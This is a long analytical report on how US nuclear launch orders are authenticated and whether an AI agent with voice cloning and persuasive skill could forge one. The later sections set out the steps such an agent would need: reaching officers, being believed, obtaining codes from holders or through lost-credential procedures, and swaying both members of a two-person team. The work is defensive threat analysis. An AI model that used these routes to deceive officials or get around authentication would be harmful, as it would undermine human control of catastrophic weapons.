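3. K equally likely keys amount to log₂K bits of uncertainty. After seeing a genuine message, the opponent has log₂K − *I* bits left to guess, so substitution succeeds with a probability of at least 2^−(log₂K − *I*).
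4. Multiplying the two minimum probabilities gives 1/K, whatever the value of *I*. Both attacks can't be less likely than 1/√K, because their product would then be less than 1/K.

The key has to protect against both attacks, and protection spent on one isn't available for the other. The best design divides it equally.

A code can be much easier to defeat than the 1/√K limit requires, where K is the number of possible keys. Ross Anderson gives an example in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. A commander can order an attack on Russia or China by sending a number from 000 to 999. The secret key determines which country gets the even numbers and what remainder a valid number must leave when divided by 337. If the remainder is 12 and Russia is even, 012 means Russia and 349 means China. An impersonator has one chance in 337 of guessing the remainder.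 But an opponent who intercepts 012 can add 337 to get 349, which is a valid order to attack the other country. This substitution always succeeds because both orders use the same remainder. The code has 674 keys, so the limit would allow a success rate as low as about one in 26.

### Two orders and two six-digit codes

Giving each order its own secret value avoids the problem. Suppose there are two possible orders, each with a random six-digit authenticator chosen independently. The recipient holds both authenticators in advance. A message consists of the order followed by six digits.

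There are two orders, each with a million possible authenticators, so M is 2,000,000. The first limit is S/M = 2/2,000,000, or one in a million. The key is the pair of authenticators, each with a million possible values, so K is 10^12 and 1/√K is also one in a million.

The code achieves this limit against both attacks, leaving each a one-in-a-million chance of success. An impersonator chooses an order and has to guess its six-digit authenticator. An opponent who intercepts one order and tries to substitute the other has to guess too, because knowing the first order's authenticator doesn't help them work out the second's.

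Separate authenticators become cumbersome when there are many orders. Johansson describes a code that gives the same protection with only two secret numbers, *a* and *b*. The orders are numbered, and the authenticator for order number *s* is the remainder when *a* + *sb* is divided by a prime number *q*. For example, if *q* = 11, *a* = 4 and *b* = 7, order 1 gives 4 + 7 = 11, so its authenticator is 0. Order 2 gives 4 + 14 = 18, so its authenticator is 7.

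An opponent who sees order 1 with its authenticator 0 knows that *a* + *b* leaves remainder 0. Eleven pairs of *a* and *b* satisfy this, and each gives a different authenticator for order 2, so the opponent can only guess. With a prime close to a million, the odds of guessing correctly are again about one in a million, even with hundreds of thousands of possible orders. But if the sender used the same key for two different orders, an opponent who saw both messages could solve for *a* and *b* and forge any order. Both sides therefore need a fresh key for each message, delivered securely in advance.

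Even a more intelligent forger, or one with unlimited computing power, has only a one-in-a-million chance of forging one of these codes, because every remaining value is equally likely. Many practical systems use more convenient methods, such as digital signatures, that rely on some calculations being hard. According to Anderson, US weapon systems use public-key cryptography, the technique behind digital signatures, so that a technician who unlocks one weapon for maintenance can't work out the code for all of them. A great advance in mathematics could in principle weaken methods like that, but not a properly used one-time code.

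Repeated attempts improve an agent's chances. An agent that could try a thousand different values against the same authenticator would have one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly, so the recipient has to limit the number of attempts and treat a failure as a warning.

### Guessing the code or asking for it

Suppose a recipient acts only if the voice is convincing and the code is right. If a clone convinces half of listeners and a blind guess at the code is right one time in a million, the impostor succeeds once in two million attempts. A perfect clone would convince every listener, but that would only double the chance of success, to one in a million.

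Suppose an impostor has a 1% chance of tricking a code holder into revealing the code. This figure is purely illustrative, but it is 10,000 times the chance of guessing the code. Even a 0.01% chance would be 100 times the chance of guessing it.

Lengthening the code to twelve digits would make a guess a million times less likely to succeed, but the overall chance would stay at almost exactly 1%. According to Anderson, the US weapons laboratories found that people couldn't use passwords longer than twelve digits under battlefield conditions.

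A cloned voice can't supply a missing code, but by sounding like a trusted superior it might persuade someone who holds the code to read it out. ViKing, an AI voice-phishing system, got a password from almost half of the volunteers it asked, without imitating anyone they knew. Trained code-holders would probably be harder to fool.

### What secret codes don't prevent

Simmons assumes that the sender and recipient trust each other completely and that the opponent doesn't have the key. A code gives no protection when those assumptions fail.

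The simplest way for a check to fail is for someone to disclose the secret it relies on. More people handle these secrets than would use them in an emergency, because others produce, deliver, store and service them. Anderson writes that designers have to consider how an attacker might deceive maintenance staff. Early code locks on US weapons had this problem because servicing a lock could expose its code. The designers ruled out using one code for every weapon and considered sharing codes within small batches, which would limit the damage from a leak. Another precaution is to let staff test a code without seeing the right answer, which worked for the AI agents in the *Aegis* experiment.

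An impostor may not need to learn the secret if they can get someone who knows it to use it. The impostor could speak to both genuine parties at once, relaying the challenge from one and the reply from the other, so that each thinks they are dealing with a colleague. If the reply proves only who is on the line, the impostor can then substitute a different order. Making the reply depend on the order as well means it won't match a different one, but this protects the recipient only if the person who supplies the reply knows exactly which order it approves.

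Codes also can't guarantee that a real order arrives. Anderson warns that even if nobody can manipulate the command channel, an opponent may still be able to block or delay orders.

Coercion defeats a code because someone who is being forced can still give the right digits. Some alarm systems have a second code that seems to work but secretly calls for help. A frightened person has to remember to use it and believe that it won't make matters worse.

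Insiders hold genuine secrets and may misuse them. Splitting control between people is the usual defence, and it also limits what an impostor gains by deceiving one of them. The crudest method gives each person half of the code, but then each already knows half of the digits. Secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979, avoids this. Anderson explains it with geometry:

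1. The code is a point on a fixed line, or axis.
2. The designer draws another line through that point in a random direction and gives each authorised minister a different point on it.
3. Any two ministers can draw the line through their points and see where it meets the axis. One minister alone could draw a line to any point on the axis, so a single share reveals nothing about the code.

The designer can also give shares to generals by adding a plane that contains the line. Any three generals, or one minister and two generals, can then recover the code. The scheme needs enough holders for some to survive an attack, but each additional holder is another person an impostor could approach. The scheme also doesn't ensure that the holders think independently, so if two ministers believe the same false story, their shares still produce the real code.

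Procedures also fail when people stop following them. In 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber by mistake. Anderson lists the checks that should have prevented this:

- Handlers had to compare the missiles with a schedule, but it was out of date.
- The ground crew had to wait for the inspection to finish, but didn't.
- The crew also had to look through small windows in the missiles to see whether the warheads were real, but didn't.
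- The driver reported the identification numbers to a control centre, where nobody checked them.
- The navigator had to inspect the missiles before take-off, but didn't look at the wing that carried the live ones.

The aircraft flew to Louisiana and stood unguarded on the runway for nine hours before anyone noticed. The five checks weren't independent, because the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist and people relied on others to do the checking. Nobody had set out to deceive them. An impostor who knew which steps staff usually skipped would have an easier task than one who faced the full official procedure.

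Some exceptions are official, such as the recovery procedures that the help-desk impostors exploited. If an organisation replaces a lost code after hearing only a familiar voice or a few personal details, an impostor can get a valid code by claiming to have lost one.

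## How is a US nuclear launch order authenticated?

A US launch order goes through two code checks before anyone turns a launch key. The president first proves their identity to a command centre with a code from a personal card. The command centre then sends the order to the launch crews as a coded message, which they check against secrets they already hold. The crews never speak to the president, so a cloned voice could matter only near the top of the chain, where the president talks to senior officers.

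Only the outline of this procedure is public. Robert Kehler, the former head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that he was limited in what he could discuss, even where others talked openly, because the war plans and processes around them are among the country's most closely guarded secrets (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Official documents confirm the main structure, but most of the detail about cards, safes, keys and timings comes from journalists and former insiders. The best known is Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the system. Knight-Boyle draws on Blair's work and on interviews with Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some of these details may be out of date.

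### Who is on the line?

A warning of attack leads to an emergency conference, which becomes a decision conference if the president wants to discuss nuclear options. According to Weaver, the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon starts and manages the conference.

Some former insiders have said the president's first warning might be a direct call to his or her mobile phone. Kehler and Weaver told Knight-Boyle that White House military staff follow a formal procedure to find the president and connect him or her to a secure line. This procedure gives the officers some of the assurance of a callback, because they chose whom to contact.

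The advisers on the line may know the president well enough to be reassured by the voice, and probably will be, but a familiar voice doesn't count as formal proof. Published accounts contain much less about how the president would know that the officers are genuine. The secure line and the aides in the room presumably provide most of that assurance.

One of those aides, an officer, carries the "football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared attack options. A former aide compared the simplified list of options to a breakfast menu. If none of them fits, Strategic Command can draw up a new one, but its lawyers and planners, and those in the defence secretary's office and on the Joint Staff, review it before the president sees it. An impostor who asked for an unusual attack would therefore involve more people.

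### The president's card

Before the command centre acts on an order, the president must give a code, often called a Gold Code, from a card that insiders call the biscuit. An opaque cover hides the codes until the president snaps it open. The National Security Agency reportedly issues new codes every day. It also supplies them to Strategic Command and to an airborne command post, so that either can identify the president if an attack destroys the Pentagon.

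In published accounts, the duty officer issues a challenge and the president answers it from the card. A correct answer shows that the speaker can read the current card, and the officer infers that the speaker is the president. The check does not depend on how the speaker sounds, so even a perfect imitation of the president's voice would fail without the card, and the president can pass with a hoarse or distorted voice.

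Other senior officers may witness the exchange. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman would join a decision conference to authenticate the president's order and make sure the president was fully informed. Extra witnesses would help if one noticed something odd about the caller, but they wouldn't be independent checks, since they would all hear the same voice and code.

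If the president calls unprompted, the officers can't take assurance from having placed the call themselves, but they have more time to ask questions. According to Knight-Boyle, the command centre would also bring in other officials and advisers. This would be a serious problem for an impostor, because some of them might know where the real president was.

### From a spoken order to a coded message

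Once the officers have identified the president and understood the order, the command centre converts it into an Emergency Action Message. Knight-Boyle, relying on a 2017 Bloomberg report, writes that the message specifies the attack plan and launch time, and includes authentication codes and codes that unlock the weapons. The centre could send it about a minute after receiving the order, and the crews would have it within seconds.

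The codes in the message prove to the crews that it came from a command centre with the right secrets. The crews rely on the command centre to have checked that the president gave the order, because the codes don't directly prove this.

An impostor who passed the check of the president's identity would not need to deceive the crews, because the real command centre would send them a valid message. To deceive the crews directly, an impostor would need the message codes, which are different from the code on the president's card.

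Operators read some of these messages aloud over long-range radio, where outsiders can hear them. The crew doesn't need to recognise the operator's voice, because it only conveys the characters of the message. An impostor who cloned the voice would still need valid codes.

Several command centres can send a launch order. If an attack destroyed those on the ground, the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, could serve as a command centre for the president and the defence secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service, a second aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and serves as an airborne launch centre for land-based missiles. These backups make a genuine order more likely to get through after an attack, but more people have to protect the means of sending one.

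### Two locks and two keys

Two officers staff each underground launch centre for the Minuteman, the US land-based nuclear missile. When an order arrives, they open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one, so neither can reach the contents alone. The safe holds sealed authenticators, which contain secret values that the crew received in advance. Both officers compare these values with the ones in the message and must agree that they match.

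A match shows the two officers that the sender had the right secret. They make the comparison without talking to the sender, so they don't rely on recognizing a voice.

The officers then enter the number of the attack plan, unlock the missiles with codes from the message, and turn their launch keys together at the set time. The key switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook on nuclear weapons, describes the two-person rule as the most important part of procedural security. The rule requires two people for all authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. Both must have passed a screening programme that includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and supervisors continue to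 assess them afterwards.

A single launch centre can't launch the missiles. According to the Bloomberg report that Knight-Boyle cites, five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 missiles. Both officers in a centre must turn their keys to cast one vote, and two votes are enough to launch. At least four officers in two centres must therefore act, but the other six can't stop the launch by refusing. If the missiles needed all five votes, an enemy could block a genuine order by destroying one centre.

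Requiring a second vote is a strong defence against a crew that acts without an order. Suppose each of the five crews had a one in 1,000 chance of trying this in a given period, and each decided independently. The chance that at least one would try is about one in 200, while the chance that at least two would is about one in 100,000.

Requiring two votes does much less to stop a forged message, because all five crews receive the same message and check it the same way. A forgery with the right values would pass in every launch centre.

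### Submarines and bombers

According to the Department of Defense, missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code sent from outside before they can use their weapons. A crew convinced by an impostor's voice would still need that code.

Knight-Boyle notes that submarine crews who had lost contact with their commanders kept some technical ability to launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices to submarine missiles.

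| | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from outside | Launch code | Authorisation code | Authorisation code for the pre-arming circuit |
| Protection against someone acting alone | Two keys in each centre and votes from two centres | Four officers must take part | Two-person rule for access to the weapons |
| Time from order to launch | As little as two minutes | About 15 minutes | Much longer, unless the aircraft are already on alert |
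| Recall after launch | Impossible | Impossible | Possible until the crew releases the weapon |

Official sources describe the codes and the two-person rule. Details of the votes, the number of submarine officers and the missile launch times come from former insiders and journalists.

Unlike a crew in a silo field, a submarine crew on patrol avoids transmitting because this could reveal the submarine's position. The captain can't easily call back to confirm an order, so the message itself has to contain all the proof that it is authentic.

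The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, both check the message. They then open a safe to get a key that the crew needs to fire the missiles. In some accounts, the combination arrives with the order and nobody on board knows it beforehand. Published accounts differ slightly on who must take part. Knight-Boyle names the captain and the navigation, missile and launch control officers, while others emphasise the captain, the executive officer and the weapons officer.

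Bombers leave more time to discover a mistake. Kehler said in his written statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2019) that bombers are no longer kept loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off unless commanders order it. To use one, an impostor would therefore have to keep up the deception while many people moved and loaded weapons. A bomber crew can also turn back, but only if a genuine order to do so reaches them in time.

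### A lock on the weapon

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. It works separately from the sealed authenticators, which help people decide whether an order is genuine. A crew that wrongly believed a caller still could not arm a locked weapon without the code.

The United States developed these locks partly because it kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, where the host's forces or an invading army might seize them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all US nuclear weapons in Europe. The armed forces had resisted the locks, fearing that a faulty one would make a weapon useless in war.

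The Department of Defense says that not every weapon has every control feature. Strategic missiles and bombers use what the department calls "system coded control", in which the coded barrier can be part of the missile or aircraft system instead of the warhead. The details of modern locks are classified, but outside experts believe that they disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong codes. An AI agent's ability to keep guessing codes would be of little use against such a lock.

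The protection also depends on how carefully people handle the codes. Blair said the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977, though the Air Force has disputed his account.

Weapons have other devices that prevent accidental detonation. One stays closed until a person enters a signal that produces a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Another responds only to the motion of a real flight. These devices protect against lightning, fires and crashes, but they don't check who gave the order.

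If an impostor passed the check of the president's identity, the locks would not help, because the command centre would send the unlocking codes along with the order.

### Nobody has to agree with the president

Officials authenticate an order to check where it came from, and have no vote on whether to carry it out. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), a directive on nuclear weapon safety, names the president as the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president doesn't need agreement from military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule a valid order. Milley described the chairman of the Joint Chiefs as part of the "chain of communication" but not of the chain of command. Franklin Miller, a nuclear policy specialist, has said the same of the defence secretary, who must verify the order but can't veto it.

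Knight-Boyle traces this policy, known as sole authority, to President Truman, who wanted to keep the decision away from generals who might use the bomb too readily. The National Security Council formally adopted it in 1948. During the Cold War, the main argument for it became the need to respond quickly to a Soviet attack.

The two-person rule therefore applies to the crews, who must follow a valid order, but not to the president, who decides whether to give one. The launch chain is designed to carry out the president's orders and reject those from an impostor.

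Senior officials have tried to add an informal check. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Near the end of President Trump's first term, Milley asked officers in the launch chain to call him about any such order. Knight-Boyle points out that officers were not obliged to follow either instruction, and that Schlesinger or Milley might have been unable to stop a launch order even if they had known about it.

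Some outside experts want the law to require another senior official to certify certain launch orders. This rule would also force an impostor to deceive a second person, but a genuine order could fail if an attack had killed that official or cut them off. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that these proposals raise constitutional questions about taking power from the president. Kehler warned at the same hearing that changes to the system could weaken deterrence or confuse the forces at a critical moment.

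Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the hearing, said that nobody could revoke an order once the president had given it and officers had verified it, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. But Kehler wrote in his statement that the president keeps the ability to terminate nuclear operations. The two statements may be compatible if the president can stop weapons that crews have not yet launched but nobody else can cancel the order. In either case, an adviser who discovered a fraud after verification would have very little time to convince anyone.

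### Refusing an illegal order

US officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. The law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons as it does to other weapons. An attack must serve a military purpose (necessity), attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality).

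At the 2017 hearing, Senator Ben Cardin asked whether the head of Strategic Command could refuse a president's order that failed these tests. PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* reports that Kehler answered "Yes", but said a "very difficult conversation" would follow. The Durango Herald reported that a president might then put a new general in charge. The Congressional Research Service expects that officers with legal doubts would more often consult the president and adjust the order than refuse it.

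An officer who refuses a lawful order risks up to five years in prison in peacetime, and possibly the death penalty in wartime. Lawyers have already reviewed the prepared attack options, which makes it harder to argue that one of them is plainly illegal. Legality also depends on the circumstances. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that he would consider a strike that killed seven million Russian civilians proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

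The duty to refuse doesn't give officers a general right to block an order they believe is lawful but disastrous. But Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that officers must also question, and ultimately refuse, orders that don't come from the appropriate authority. An officer who suspects that a caller is impersonating the president therefore has a legal reason to stop and question the order.

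In practice, only a few people could judge whether an order was legal. Senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command can see the warning data and question the president, but a missile crew underground can't. Feaver told senators that crews presume an order is legal if it has come through the proper chain. Kehler said that senior leaders had to resolve any legal concerns for the crews. If a deception got past those leaders, anyone lower in the chain would therefore be unlikely to object on legal grounds.

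### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Major Harold Hering, a decorated Vietnam veteran, was training to join a Minuteman crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. During a class, he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles had come from "a sane president". Nixon was then in office and embroiled in the Watergate scandal.

The Air Force took Hering off the course. He wanted to know what checks existed to stop a president from giving an unlawful order, and when he didn't get a satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties. The Air Force moved to discharge him instead. At the inquiry, the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether a launch order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge, and he left the Air Force in 1975.

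General Russell Dougherty later said Hering had attached his own conditions to obeying a launch order. Hering denied this and said he had always been willing to turn his key, but would have done so with a troubled conscience if he didn't know what checks the president faced.

The Air Force's position had a practical basis, since crews that investigated the president's reasons would reject or delay some genuine orders. But Hering had recognized that the crew's procedure doesn't test whether the president's decision is sound. The codes show where an order came from, and they would match even if the president was unstable, had misunderstood the warning or had just been deceived.

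## What would impersonating an authorised officer require?

To forge a US launch order by impersonation, an AI agent would need five things to go its way in the same attempt:

1. It reaches someone who can act on the order, over a channel that person accepts.
2. That person believes the agent is who it claims to be.
3. Belief is enough to make the person act, or the agent also holds the current secret.
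4. A second person agrees.
5. Nobody cross-checks the order in time to stop it.

A more persuasive agent would be believed more often and would do somewhat better at most of the other steps, but it couldn't make a wrong code match.

The agent would also have to choose whom to impersonate. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, so a general's voice wouldn't be enough. Voice cloning wouldn't help the agent deceive the crews directly, because it would have to imitate a coded message from a command centre.

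### Reaching someone who can act

Published accounts suggest that even if a caller somehow reached a launch crew, the crew would have no procedure for acting on a launch order given by telephone.

A command centre accepts spoken orders, but after a warning of attack its officers contact the president themselves. The agent would therefore have to pose as the president calling unprompted, which would give the officers time to ask questions.

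Persuasion helps wherever a person decides whether to put a call through, as somebody did for the man who threatened Pakistan's president in 2008, but it doesn't give a caller access to a closed military network. An agent might get into one by breaking the technology, though that would depend little on its conversational skill.

### Being believed

A cloned voice and a persuasive manner help most at this step, but officers would weigh the call against what else they knew. Robert Kehler, the former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would look for an "entering argument", a reason to be discussing nuclear weapons at all. He thought a president would most likely raise the subject during a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary, or during a regional war that involved one or had grown larger than expected. Without such a reason, Kehler said, the officer who takes the call should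 tell the president "we need more information".

An agent can't convince these officers of a crisis that isn't happening, because they have their own warning displays and intelligence reports. But during a real crisis, it could fit its story to events they already knew about, so it would be most believable when a false order would do the most damage.

Some of the officers' questions would test reasoning, and a model that out-argues champion debaters in text might answer those well. The officers could check the answers to other questions, such as where the president is and who is in the room.

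### Does the caller need a secret?

A caller who is believed to be an authorised officer may get information from an assistant, but being believed is not enough to cause a launch. The command centre asks for a code from the president's card, and the crews compare the order with sealed authenticators.

Persuasion can't change whether two authentication values match, and the officer comparing them must reject even a near match. An exceptionally persuasive agent might convince an officer to ignore a mismatch, but it would have to get a trained person to break the rule that the whole procedure exists to enforce.

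The people who hold the secrets are a more promising target because they can be persuaded. The agent would have to find someone with access to the right value while it was still current, and custody rules often mean it would have to persuade two people together. The procedure for replacing lost credentials is another possible weakness. Published accounts don't explain how officials check a request to replace the president's missing card, and the help-desk frauds succeeded through this kind of procedure.

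### The second person

The two-person rule is strong when the two people judge separately. Suppose a crew member would act on a message with the wrong values one time in 1,000. Two crew members who decided independently would both act on it one time in a million. But if the second acts on it in one out of ten cases where the first already has, both would do so one time in 10,000.

A persuasive caller can make two officers' decisions less independent. A story that convinces one officer will often convince another who hears it at the same time, and a junior officer may defer to a senior one. Comparing codes protects against this because the second officer can check the codes rather than rely only on the first officer's reaction.

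### Cross-checking in time

A telephone call to the real president, an aide or a bodyguard could expose a forged order, as could a live television broadcast of the president. Someone would need to check before the command centre transmitted the order, because land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive it.

An impostor could offer reasons for haste or secrecy, as the corporate fraudsters did. Officers who followed the usual procedure would convene a conference anyway. But Knight-Boyle notes that advisers may be unreachable in an emergency and that a president may choose not to consult them, so a call with almost no advisers would be suspicious but could be genuine.

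### How much does persuasion change the odds?

| What has to happen | What better persuasion adds | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the right person | A better chance that somebody puts the call through | Access to a closed network |
| The person believes it | A great deal, especially with a good clone | A crisis that the officers' own information confirms |
| Belief is enough, or the agent has the secret | A chance of winning over someone who holds the secret | A matching value |
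| The second person agrees | A story that may sway both people at once | A matching value for the second person to see |
| Nobody cross-checks in time | An excuse for haste or secrecy | The real president's silence |

Some invented numbers show how uneven the effect is. In this example, an ordinary caller has a 10% chance of reaching the right person, a 20% chance of being believed, a 50% chance of winning over the second person, a 50% chance of escaping a cross-check, and a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. The caller would succeed at all five steps about once in 200 million attempts.

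On these numbers, a caller whose persuasion is certain to succeed at everything except the code gets through once in a million attempts. An ordinary caller who already has the right code gets through about once in 200. Having the code therefore improves an ordinary caller's chances a million-fold, while perfect persuasion improves them 200-fold.

Multiplying five guessed probabilities nearly always gives a small number, so the calculation deserves some suspicion. It treats the steps as independent, although a crisis could make several easier at once. It also leaves out ways of getting a code without guessing it, such as through a cooperative code holder or a lost card. Including these could raise the total far more than any improvement in the caller's voice. How well people have protected the real codes is therefore better evidence than the odds of guessing them.

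### Missing cards

Knight-Boyle repeats reports that President Clinton's codes were missing for months. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff late in Clinton's presidency, told the story in his 2010 memoir, *Without Hesitation*. A Pentagon official was supposed to inspect the codes every month. An aide said the president had them but was in an important meeting, so the official left. The same thing happened the next month. The aide did not admit the codes were gone until they were due to be replaced.

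Robert Patterson, an Air Force officer who carried the football for Clinton, has also written that the president lost his codes. He dates the discovery to 1998, about two years earlier than Shelton does. There may have been two losses, or one of the men may have misremembered the date.

The president's authority and an urgent meeting persuaded the inspector to leave without seeing the codes. Fraud victims give in for the same reasons, though nobody seems to have been trying to deceive him.

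Anyone who found the card while its codes were current would have had valid codes, which a voice clone lacks. They would still have needed to recognise the card, reach a command centre while posing as the president and convince officers who could find out where Clinton was. There is no public report that anyone found it. It is also unclear how long the card would have been useful to an impostor, because Knight-Boyle describes a code that changes daily, while Shelton describes replacement every few months.

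The more likely harm was that a genuine presidential order would be delayed or blocked. For months Clinton could not have used that card to prove who he was and would have depended on some backup that the published accounts don't describe.

Ronald Reagan's card was missing for a much shorter time in 1981, after hospital staff discarded it with his clothes. Someone who took it from the bin and telephoned as Reagan would have struggled to be believed, because the shooting had been on television and the president was in surgery. The loss hindered the real president more than it would have helped an impostor. Knight-Boyle also mentions a story that Jimmy Carter sent his codes to the dry cleaner's in a suit pocket, but treats it as a rumour.

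### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried that a real code might delay a wartime launch. He said crews had to confirm, as part of their checklist, that the dials still read zero. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair's experience in the launch centres gives his account some weight, but the public record doesn't settle the dispute.

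If Blair was right, the missiles had no effective coded barrier against their own crews until 1977, and enough crew members acting together could have launched them without a code from outside. The zeros would have unlocked the missiles, but they would have helped a stranger on the telephone much less, because a forged order still wouldn't have matched the sealed authenticators. The stranger would have needed to persuade crews in two launch centres to turn their keys without a valid order.

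### The cheating scandal

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test. Investigators found the cheating while looking into suspected drug offences. Some officers had texted answers to others, and more had known and kept quiet. The number implicated grew from 34 to about 90, close to half of the base's launch officers, and the Air Force later removed nine commanders.

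The officers shared classified test answers over ordinary mobile phones. The answers contained no valid codes and could not have launched anything, but an eavesdropper might have learned something about procedure from them, which could have made an impostor sound better informed.

The silence about the cheating at Malmstrom is more worrying than the cheating itself, because the two-person rule assumes that an officer will object when a colleague does something wrong. Dozens of officers saw colleagues break a rule and didn't report it. They may have thought a test was trivial compared with a launch, and commanders had encouraged the cheating by treating perfect scores as the way to promotion. Still, people who share a guilty secret are less independent of each other, and a manipulator who learned of it could use it to threaten them.

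Of these lapses, only the missing presidential cards could have given an outsider a secret that the launch procedure requires. That lapse also involved the president, whom officers can't easily discipline or replace.

### Guarding against insiders and manipulation

The armed forces screen and monitor nuclear personnel through the Personnel Reliability Program. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues report changes such as heavy drinking, debt, depression or a new prescription, and a commander can suspend someone's access during an investigation. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician who studied the programme, found that it removed between 2.5% and 5% of certified people each year from 1975 to 1990. So the first screening missed many problems, or new ones developed, and monitoring caught at least some of them.

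The programme looks mainly for people who might be unstable, disloyal or open to bribery or blackmail, but social engineering often works on people with none of these problems. A reliability programme should approve a conscientious officer who respects rank and wants to help, yet someone impersonating a general would hope to reach just such an officer. Screening therefore protects better against corrupt insiders than against honest ones who are deceived.

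Drills help protect against deception because a crew that has rehearsed the same steps many times is likely to notice an order that arrives by the wrong route or leaves out a step. But repetition can also make compliance automatic. If every practice order were valid, crews would learn to expect valid orders, so a good drill includes invalid ones that the crew should reject. Command-centre exercises could likewise include a convincing caller who has no code. These exercises need care, since a drill call in Hawaii once set off a real public alert.

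Under split knowledge, no one person holds a whole secret, so a manipulator must deceive at least two people, who may check with each other. This works less well if both parts are kept in the same office, or if one colleague routinely lends the other their part to save time.

Inspections should catch shortcuts like these, but only if inspectors look at the item they are checking. Shelton wrote that, after Clinton's codes were lost, the Pentagon required inspectors to see the codes in person.

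### The failsafe review

"Failsafe" is the usual term for safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) describes the main precedent for a government review of these safeguards. Senator Sam Nunn urged President George H. W. Bush's administration to set up an independent commission. The commission, chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, called for more than 50 steps in 1992. Andreasen, a former National Security Council official, links the commission's work to changes meant to rule out an unauthorised launch from a submarine.

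In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a new independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, one purpose was to prevent "cyber-related and other risks" that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use. That wording would cover a forged order. It might also cover a genuine order based on deception, since the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that campaigned for the review, wanted it to cover mistaken use after a false warning.

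Andreasen expected the results in autumn 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review finished that year and that Congress received a briefing, but gives none of the review's findings. The Congressional Research Service's January 2026 primer mentions the order for the review without reporting an outcome. There are good reasons to keep weaknesses in nuclear command secret, but the secrecy means that outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers considered cloned voices or whether the Pentagon has acted on their advice. Because the review ended in 2024, it could not have tested the AI agents of 2026.

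### Section 1638 and what followed

Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 is the closest US law has come to the subject. It states as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it names three:

- how the weapons systems function
- "the validation of communication from command authorities"
- the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision

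The part about validation matters most for impersonation. A command centre might someday want AI to screen incoming messages or judge whether a caller sounds like the president. A good voice clone could fool such a tool, and the policy is a good reason not to let the tool replace the codes. But the policy is a statement of what AI "should not" do, and the published summaries mention no test that a system must pass.

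Official statements since then have dealt mostly with AI inside the US system. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) records his promise to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Keeping a human in the loop guards against software that launches a weapon by itself, but not against a caller who deceives that human.

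The Pentagon seems to have been slow to adopt AI in nuclear operations. In War on the Rocks' June 2026 interview *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that such use was "clearly taking a back seat". They said work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3, while the department concentrated on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

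The defence act for 2026 deals more directly with senior officials' communications by requiring the Pentagon to acquire secure, encrypted phones, according to the legislative information site Legis1. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the phones are for senior leaders and staff on sensitive missions, and also lists a new policy on threats unique to AI. Better phones would protect officials' contacts and messages, but they would not protect an official who answers a stranger on another device.

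The Pentagon told Congress in March 2026 that it was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" in place of a full nuclear posture review, according to *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026). The new review concentrates on how many weapons the United States needs and whether to add shorter-range ones. The Biden administration used the 2022 posture review to endorse the failsafe review and promise to keep humans in the loop. Because the new review is narrower, it may leave out both subjects.

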